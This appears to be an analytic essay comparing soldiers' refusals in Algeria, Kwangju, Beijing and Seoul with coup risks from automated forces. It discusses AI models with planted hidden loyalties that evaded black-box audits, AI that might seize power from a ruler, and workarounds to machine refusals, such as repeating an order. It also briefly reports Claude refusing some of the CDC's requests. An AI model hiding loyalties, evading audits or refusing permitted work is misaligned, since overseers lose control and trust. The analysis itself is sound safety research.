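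Both studies could be right, because conscription may mainly affect whether people dare to protest. If people believe that conscripts won't shoot, more will protest, and a very large crowd can bring down a government even if conscripts are no gentler than other soldiers on any particular day. Larger crowds might also explain why these governments deploy troops more often.

*Military Repression and Restraint in Algeria* (Grewal, 2023) reports a survey of 2,235 current and former members of the military, recruited through Facebook advertisements during the Algerian protests. Of those asked, 73.5% expected the army to refuse an order to repress the protesters, and 10.5% expected it to obey. Conscripts and volunteers did not differ significantly once Grewal allowed for other factors.

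Conscripts and volunteers responded differently to the protesters' slogan that the army and the people were brothers. Reminding conscripts of it made them about 10 percentage points more likely to expect restraint, while reminding volunteers made them about 8 points less likely to. Each group in the experiment probably included only about a hundred conscripts, so the true effect could be much smaller. Senior officers cared more about whether the protests were peaceful. Those who saw them as completely nonviolent were about 35 points more likely to expect restraint, but this estimate is based on only 70 officers.

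The survey may understate the effect of conscription, because it missed conscripts too poor to be online. But Algeria's history suggests that conscription was not the deciding factor. In 2019 the army's chief of staff demanded that President Abdelaziz Bouteflika leave office, and Bouteflika resigned within hours. The army also relied on conscripts in 1988, when it killed hundreds of people during riots.

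In *Disaggregating Defection*, Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2025) find that nonviolent campaigns make security forces more likely to shirk, criticize the government or withdraw their support, while desertion and switching sides are more common when the opposition is violent.

### Soldiers who fired in Kwangju and Beijing

In May 1980 Chun Doo-hwan, the general who then controlled South Korea, sent troops to put down protests in the south-western city of Kwangju. Hundreds of people died. According to Croissant and colleagues, the troops came from Chun's home region, Kyongsang, while the protesters were mostly students, members of illegal unions and local people. These differences may have made it easier for the soldiers to see the protesters as enemies.

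When the Chinese government sent the army against protesters in Beijing in 1989, the army had no record of large-scale abuses, and many of its rank and file were conscripts. In May, crowds blocked the first troops to arrive, and the soldiers withdrew without a massacre. Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Army near Beijing, refused to lead his men into the city.

The leadership replaced Xu and later imprisoned him. His refusal did not delay the crackdown, because the government had more than two weeks to find someone else. On the night of 3 June the 38th Army fought its way towards Tiananmen Square, shooting civilians along the route. There were isolated reports of soldiers making friends with protesters, but no whole unit changed sides.

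### Seoul, December 2024

South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law at about 10:30 p.m. on 3 December 2024, in what amounted to an attempted self-coup. The constitution allowed a majority of the National Assembly to end martial law, so the outcome depended on whether 151 of its 300 members could meet and vote before soldiers stopped them.

The helicopters carrying special forces landed shortly before midnight, about 40 minutes late. An officer at the Capital Defense Command later testified that he had held up their permission to fly because nobody would tell him what the flights were for. Some of the soldiers broke windows to get into the main building, where Assembly staff had piled up furniture and sprayed the soldiers with fire extinguishers.

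Kwak Jong-keun, who led the Special Warfare Command, testified that Yoon telephoned him at around 12:30 a.m. and told him to break down the doors and drag out the people inside. Yoon denied that he meant lawmakers. Cho Sung-hyun, a colonel in the Capital Defense Command, testified that his commander also ordered him to remove lawmakers, and that he questioned the order and told reinforcements to wait on the far side of the Han River. At about 1 a.m., all 190 lawmakers present voted to end martial law, and the troops soon began to leave.

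In April 2025 South Korea's Constitutional Court removed President Yoon Suk Yeol from office. It found that he had ordered commanders to have lawmakers dragged out of the National Assembly. It credited the lawmakers' quick vote to lift martial law to citizens' resistance and to soldiers and police carrying out their duties passively. The soldiers did not refuse outright, since they boarded the helicopters, landed at the Assembly and forced their way in, but many of them moved slowly and nobody fired.

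These special forces were career soldiers, so their restraint had little to do with conscription. Paratroopers from the Special Warfare Command had also taken part in the killings in Kwangju 44 years earlier. By 2024 the command's officers had spent their careers in a democracy whose courts had convicted Chun for his part in the killings. They also had to act against elected politicians, in front of cameras, on orders that many of them could see were probably illegal.

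### How often refusal decides, and who refuses

The 40 crises allow a rough estimate of how often refusal changes the outcome. Dictators fell within a year in 63% of the crises in which the army used force. At that rate, nine or ten of the 15 dictators whose armies refused would have fallen even if their armies had obeyed. Thirteen of them did fall, so refusal would have changed the outcome in only three or four cases.

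That figure is probably too low, because some rulers fell after their armies first used force and then broke apart. Venezuela's Marcos Pérez Jiménez, for example, fled in 1958 after mutinies. Refusal also seems to matter more for whether democracy follows. Five years later, 12 of the 15 countries were democracies, compared with about four if they had become democracies at the same rate as countries whose armies used force. Some of that gap may exist because armies are more willing to refuse where democracy already has good prospects.

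Commanders made the decision in most of these refusals. Croissant and colleagues count an army as refusing only if it does so as an institution, which usually means that its commanders decide. Conscripts can influence that decision without disobeying anyone. In Grewal's survey, 71% of respondents agreed that soldiers would not fire on their countrymen even if officers wanted to preserve the system. A general who believes this has a good reason not to give the order to fire, since it could split the army. But career soldiers also held back in Seoul, and conscripts fired in Beijing, so a commander's ties to the ruler and view of the order probably matter more than how the army recruits.

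The more people an order has to pass through, the more likely it is that at least one will refuse. Suppose an illegal order needs ten people to carry it out, and each has a 5% chance of refusing, whatever the others do. The chance that at least one refuses is then 40%. If the order needs only three people, the chance is 14%. Real refusals are rarely independent, because people watch each other. One refusal also achieves little if the ruler can find a replacement in time. Yoon needed a great many people to act before lawmakers could vote to lift martial law, and they voted about two and a half hours after he declared it.

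## How machine forces would change the risk of coups

Automated forces would probably make takeovers by sitting rulers easier. Yoon Suk Yeol's attempt failed partly because soldiers and officers delayed carrying out orders, with some troops waiting on the far side of the Han River. Machines that simply obeyed him would not have delayed. The effect on coups against rulers is less clear, because fewer officers could attempt one but each would control more force.

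### Obedient machines, hidden loyalties and exclusive access

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make the most detailed case for worrying about this in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI. They argue that AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power, even in an established democracy. Their definition of "coup" includes takeovers by heads of state and AI company executives as well as by military officers.

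The first concern in the report is that developers could build AI systems that obey one person, whereas a leader has to earn and keep the loyalty of human soldiers. This could happen without anyone plotting a coup. In one scenario, a government rushes to buy robot soldiers because a rival power is threatening it. The head of state insists that the robots obey the commander-in-chief, and nobody settles what they should do if an order is illegal. The robots are trained partly to follow the law and partly to follow the leader, so they might carry out an illegal order.

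AI systems could also have hidden loyalties, appearing to serve the government while serving someone else. Davidson and his co-authors think company executives are the most likely source, especially once AI does most of a company's research and few employees are left to notice. If each generation of AI helps to build the next, a hidden loyalty could spread long before an army tests any of the systems.

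Finally, a few people might have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or designing weapons. They could use it to take over the army's machines or build their own. They could also use it to help with an ordinary coup. Naunihal Singh argues that officers join a coup when they expect other officers to join. If most officers relied on the same AI adviser, whoever controlled it could tell them all at once that the coup had already succeeded.

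*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that foreign enemies might also seize an automated army. A cyber-attack could give them control of a country's weapons, which bombing can only destroy.

### How near the technology is

Forethought's April 2025 report assumes much more capable AI than existed at the time, including systems that surpass the best human experts at the skills needed to seize power and robots that can fully replace soldiers. According to the report, many researchers and industry leaders thought AI could plausibly surpass human experts within five or ten years. The dangers from obedient machines and hidden loyalties also depend on armies or governments using such systems widely.

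By late 2026 the software was much closer to this than the robots were. In April the AI company Anthropic announced a programme to use its new model, Mythos, to defend computer systems against attack. It briefed senior American officials before giving anyone outside the company access, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). This was a cautious way to release a powerful system, but it meant that only a small group could use it at first. The Pentagon, meanwhile, was starting to deploy advanced models adapted for military use.

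Robots are further behind. In Ukraine, people still steer nearly all of them, and infantry still have to hold the ground. But a takeover may require less of robots than a war does. Forces in Ukraine have to hold the front for years, while the outcome in Seoul depended on one building for about two and a half hours. Forethought also points out that a few battalions have been enough for some coups, as long as the rest of the army didn't intervene.

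### Fewer plotters and fewer people to refuse

Suppose a ruler needs n people for a takeover, and each refuses with probability p, whatever the others do. The chance that all of them comply is

(1 − p)^n

The same people may also be a danger to the ruler. Suppose each is a commander who, using invented probabilities, has a 10% chance of refusing the ruler's order and a 0.5% chance of attempting a coup in any year. If n commanders decide independently, the chance that at least one attempts a coup in a given year is 1 − (1 − 0.005)^n. The table shows how both risks change as machines reduce the number of commanders.

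| Commanders | Chance of at least one coup attempt in a year | Chance that all obey if the ruler attempts a takeover |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 9.5% | 12% |
| 10 | 4.9% | 35% |
| 4 | 2.0% | 66% |
| 1 | 0.5% | 90% |

Machine forces would reduce the army's threat to the ruler but increase the ruler's threat to everyone else. The last column probably understates that increase, because it covers only cases where the ruler attempts a takeover, and a ruler who expects to be obeyed is more likely to attempt one.

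The fall in coup attempts is less certain. When four commanders control what 20 used to, each has five times as much force and needs fewer allies. If that makes each five times as likely to attempt a coup, the yearly risk is 9.6%, about the same as before. A ruler could avoid the risk from commanders by controlling every machine directly, but would then have to fear the people who write the software and anyone who can break into it.

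### When people watch one another

Suppose instead that soldiers follow one another's lead. On nine occasions out of ten, they expect the others to obey, and each has a 1% chance of refusing. On the tenth, they expect the others to refuse, and each has a 91% chance of refusing. The average chance of refusal is still 10%, but most refusals now happen together.

| People needed | All comply, if they decide independently | All comply, if they follow one another |
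| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 12% | 74% |
| 4 | 66% | 86% |

Cutting the number of people from 20 to four now helps the ruler by only 12 percentage points, compared with 54 before. If soldiers mostly follow one another, a large army was always a weaker safeguard than the simple formula suggests, so a ruler gains less by shrinking it. The main protection is the one-in-ten chance that the mood turns, which remains until the last few people are removed. A large army may still offer some extra protection, because it is more likely to include someone willing to refuse first.

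The formula also assumes that the ruler can't replace anyone. If each of the 20 people has a substitute who also has an independent 10% chance of refusing, the chance of filling every post rises from 12% to 82%. When General Xu Qinxian refused in 1989, the Chinese government found another commander.

Machines can behave even more alike than soldiers in a crowd. A thousand robots running the same software will usually respond to an order in the same way, so they count as one soldier in the formula. The ruler loses the whole force at once if the software rejects the order, but if the software accepts it, there will be no hesitation to spread from one robot to the others.

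### Who could refuse instead of soldiers

When soldiers leave the chain of command, other people gain some power to refuse, and in principle so do the AI systems.

| Who | What they could refuse to do | How a ruler might get round it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operators | Carry out the order | Choose a small number of loyal operators |
| Maintainers | Repair and charge the machines | Finish before the machines need attention |
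| Programmers | Remove legal limits from the software | Use other programmers, or AI |
| Suppliers | Sell or update the systems | Buy from a competitor, or use what has already arrived |
| AI systems | Follow an illegal order | Retrain or replace them |

Operators are the closest replacement for soldiers, because they have to act on the day of the coup. Maintainers have little influence over a takeover that lasts one night, but they could have more afterwards, when the ruler has to stay in power. Ukraine's robot units need mechanics, welders and radio technicians, and a long strike by such people could leave a ruler with very few working machines.

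Programmers and suppliers are a riskier safeguard against coups, because anyone who can remotely make an army's machines refuse an order may also be able to make them obey someone else. A company with that power could stop a president's takeover, but its executives would also be better placed to attempt their own.

In 2025, Anthropic's AI model, Claude, refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic then worked with the government to let the agency do its work. The incident shows that a model can refuse an official and that its maker can then remove the obstacle, though it had nothing to do with illegal orders.

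### What Anthropic's refusal achieved

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in 2026 shows that a supplier can refuse a government, although the Pentagon had not asked for help with a takeover. In late 2025 it asked the company to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for either. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written about the danger of "AI-enabled totalitarianism", so concern about the abuse of power was part of the background.

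On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. He said the Pentagon had many other suppliers, who would never hold "any veto power" over it. He threatened either to blacklist Anthropic if it refused or to compel it under the Defense Production Act. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth designated the company a risk to national security.

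Anthropic had much less power to refuse than a soldier does. Its restrictions existed only in a contract, and it could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do. It also could not alter or shut down a model it had already delivered, so its refusal mattered mainly for future models. A Pentagon official said that Anthropic's leaders had proposed in December 2025 that the department call them in real time to request exceptions. That would have brought the company closer to a soldier's position, but the Pentagon could still have used the model without its approval.

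The Pentagon could also turn to other suppliers. It already works with OpenAI, Google and xAI as well as Anthropic, according to contracts obtained by The Intercept's Sam Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. In September, it expected to finish moving all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. A ruler who plans ahead could wait seven months for a new supplier, but one who needs a replacement immediately could not. Still, officials kept discussing Mythos with Anthropic after the ban, which suggests that a company with an unusually good model keeps some bargaining power.

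Several suppliers restrain a ruler more when the ruler needs all of them than when one is enough, as it was for the Pentagon in its dispute with Anthropic. If there are four suppliers and each independently has a 50% chance of refusing, all four comply only 6% of the time, but at least one complies 94% of the time.

Anthropic says the blacklisting that followed its refusal has also cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Courts have disagreed about whether the blacklisting was legal. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticizing it, though she added that the Pentagon was free to choose its suppliers. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. Anthropic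 has asked the full appeals court to rehear that case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it. Anthropic argues that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

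The government has a reasonable case for not giving a company this kind of veto. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objects that a supplier creates uncertainty for the military if it keeps control over lawful uses of a system that a mission depends on. Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. The objection is much weaker when a company refuses only illegal orders, since a contract for "all lawful uses" does not permit those either. But under such a contract, the Pentagon is the first to judge what is lawful.

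The appeals court's reasoning also weakens the hope that AI systems themselves will refuse illegal orders. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. At the hearing in May, he had worried that Claude might not work as the government wanted, and Judge Neomi Rao called it a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. These are sensible worries about a weapon in wartime, but a machine that can refuse an illegal order must sometimes fail to do what its commander wants. An army that treats every such failure as a defect will try to remove the machine's ability to refuse.

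### People still in the chain, rival forces and unreliable machines

No army is close to replacing all its people, so for years a ruler will still need operators, mechanics and ordinary soldiers. That makes a takeover using only machines unlikely in the near future, but it is less reassuring about takeovers that use both machines and people. Which units are automated matters more than how much of the army is. A small automated force guarding the capital could be very useful to a ruler seizing power, while robots that carry supplies to a distant border would be little use.

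De Bruin's findings on rival forces suggest that giving rival services separate machines would make it harder for an officer to seize power. This division would protect much less against a president who commands all the services, unless someone else could block the president's orders.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure, because "machine loyalty" only imitates human loyalty and AI agents may behave unpredictably, break the law or undermine the regime. It also argues that automation would leave these states with more unemployed and discontented citizens. These risks should worry a ruler, but a takeover depends on machines obeying reliably, not on their loyalty being sincere. Even unreliable machines may not prevent a takeover. Forethought suggests that a ruler could seize power with AI that only appears obedient, and then lose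 that power to the AI.

### Safeguards and their costs

Forethought wants developers to train military AI to follow the law and refuse illegal orders, even if a commander insists that they are legal. This could work well for a plainly illegal order, such as dragging lawmakers out of parliament. But rulers often have a legal excuse. South Korea's constitution gives the president the power to declare martial law, and the argument over Yoon's declaration was about whether he had used that power lawfully.

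Machines designed to refuse illegal orders need some way to determine which orders are illegal. If they always defer to a court or committee, its members could order them to seize power. If they interpret the law themselves, they may act on a loophole that nobody expected. Commanders may also distrust a weapon that might refuse an order on legal grounds during a battle, and an enemy could try to trick it into refusing legitimate orders.

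A ruler can also repeat an order that a machine has refused. If a system refuses an illegal order 95% of the time, and each attempt is independent, it has a 92% chance of complying at least once in 50 attempts. A general who asked 50 colonels would probably face a scandal before he found a willing one. The system therefore needs to report illegal orders to someone outside the ruler's control as well as refuse them. Forethought recommends such reporting, but false alarms could expose military secrets.

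Another proposal is to divide command so that no one person controls enough machines for a coup. Junior officers could each command a small group of machines, or large operations could need approval from several senior officials, perhaps with a court able to veto them. More people could then block a coup by refusing to take part, but getting approval takes time, and an enemy could paralyse the army by killing the officials. The ruler may also fill these posts with loyalists. Five officials who each have a 10% chance of refusing all comply 59% of the time, while five loyalists who each have a 1% chance all comply 95% of the time. One compromise would be to require more approvals for using machines at home than for defending against a foreign attack.

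Independent checks could catch hidden loyalties before an army buys a system. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) tested this by building models of three sizes with hidden loyalties. Auditors who could examine only a model's answers usually missed the loyalties, but did better when they knew whom the model was supposed to serve. Monitoring the training data reliably found the examples that had planted the loyalty.

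This is good evidence that auditors need to see how developers made a system as well as what it does. But fuller access makes secrets more likely to leak, and a dishonest developer could still hide some of the data. Auditors may also need AI about as good as the developer's. They could get it more easily if several companies are at the frontier, so Forethought opposes merging them into one national project unless necessary to reduce other risks. It accepts that a single project could offer better protection against theft and less pressure to race.

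Forethought also wants armies to use AI from several developers, so that a hidden loyalty in one company's AI can't affect every weapon. But having more suppliers weakens the hope that they will block illegal requests, because a ruler refused by one company could try another. An army could reduce this risk by requiring systems from different suppliers to approve an operation together, though this would cause more delays and failures. Forethought's proposed remote off-switch could stop a robot coup, but it would also let whoever controlled it disarm the country.

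The last safeguard is to reserve certain jobs for people. Forethought tentatively suggests that autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens, and that only human soldiers should deal with an uprising. Soldiers would then decide whether to shoot. They might do so, as they did in Kwangju and Beijing, and a ruler could fill the human units with loyalists. A ruler might also get around these rules by claiming that protesters were working for a foreign enemy, or by using robots to surround a crowd without firing. A large human force would also be expensive, and governments short of recruits might struggle to raise one.

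Some leaders would use the safeguards for their own ends. One reader of the report's summary on the Alignment Forum, *AI-enabled coups*, suggested, only as something to consider, that leaders might install allies to supervise AI companies and call it protection against a coup. Forethought concedes that a determined leader could remove many safeguards, but argues that many leaders would try to seize power only if it were easy, so even imperfect obstacles would prevent some attempts.

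It described contracts as especially promising because a government can't change a supplier's terms by itself. The Anthropic dispute has weakened that argument. The Pentagon never got Anthropic to drop its last two restrictions, but it found other suppliers, and in January 2026 Hegseth ordered it to include "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services.

The United States already has partial versions of some of these safeguards. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new Claude model before approving it for operational use, and Anthropic doesn't run or supervise the tests. The Pentagon also buys AI from several companies. The 2023 version of its autonomous weapons policy, Directive 3000.09, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. But the directive sets no minimum number of people, and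 all three arrangements depend on the executive branch, which a president attempting a takeover would lead.
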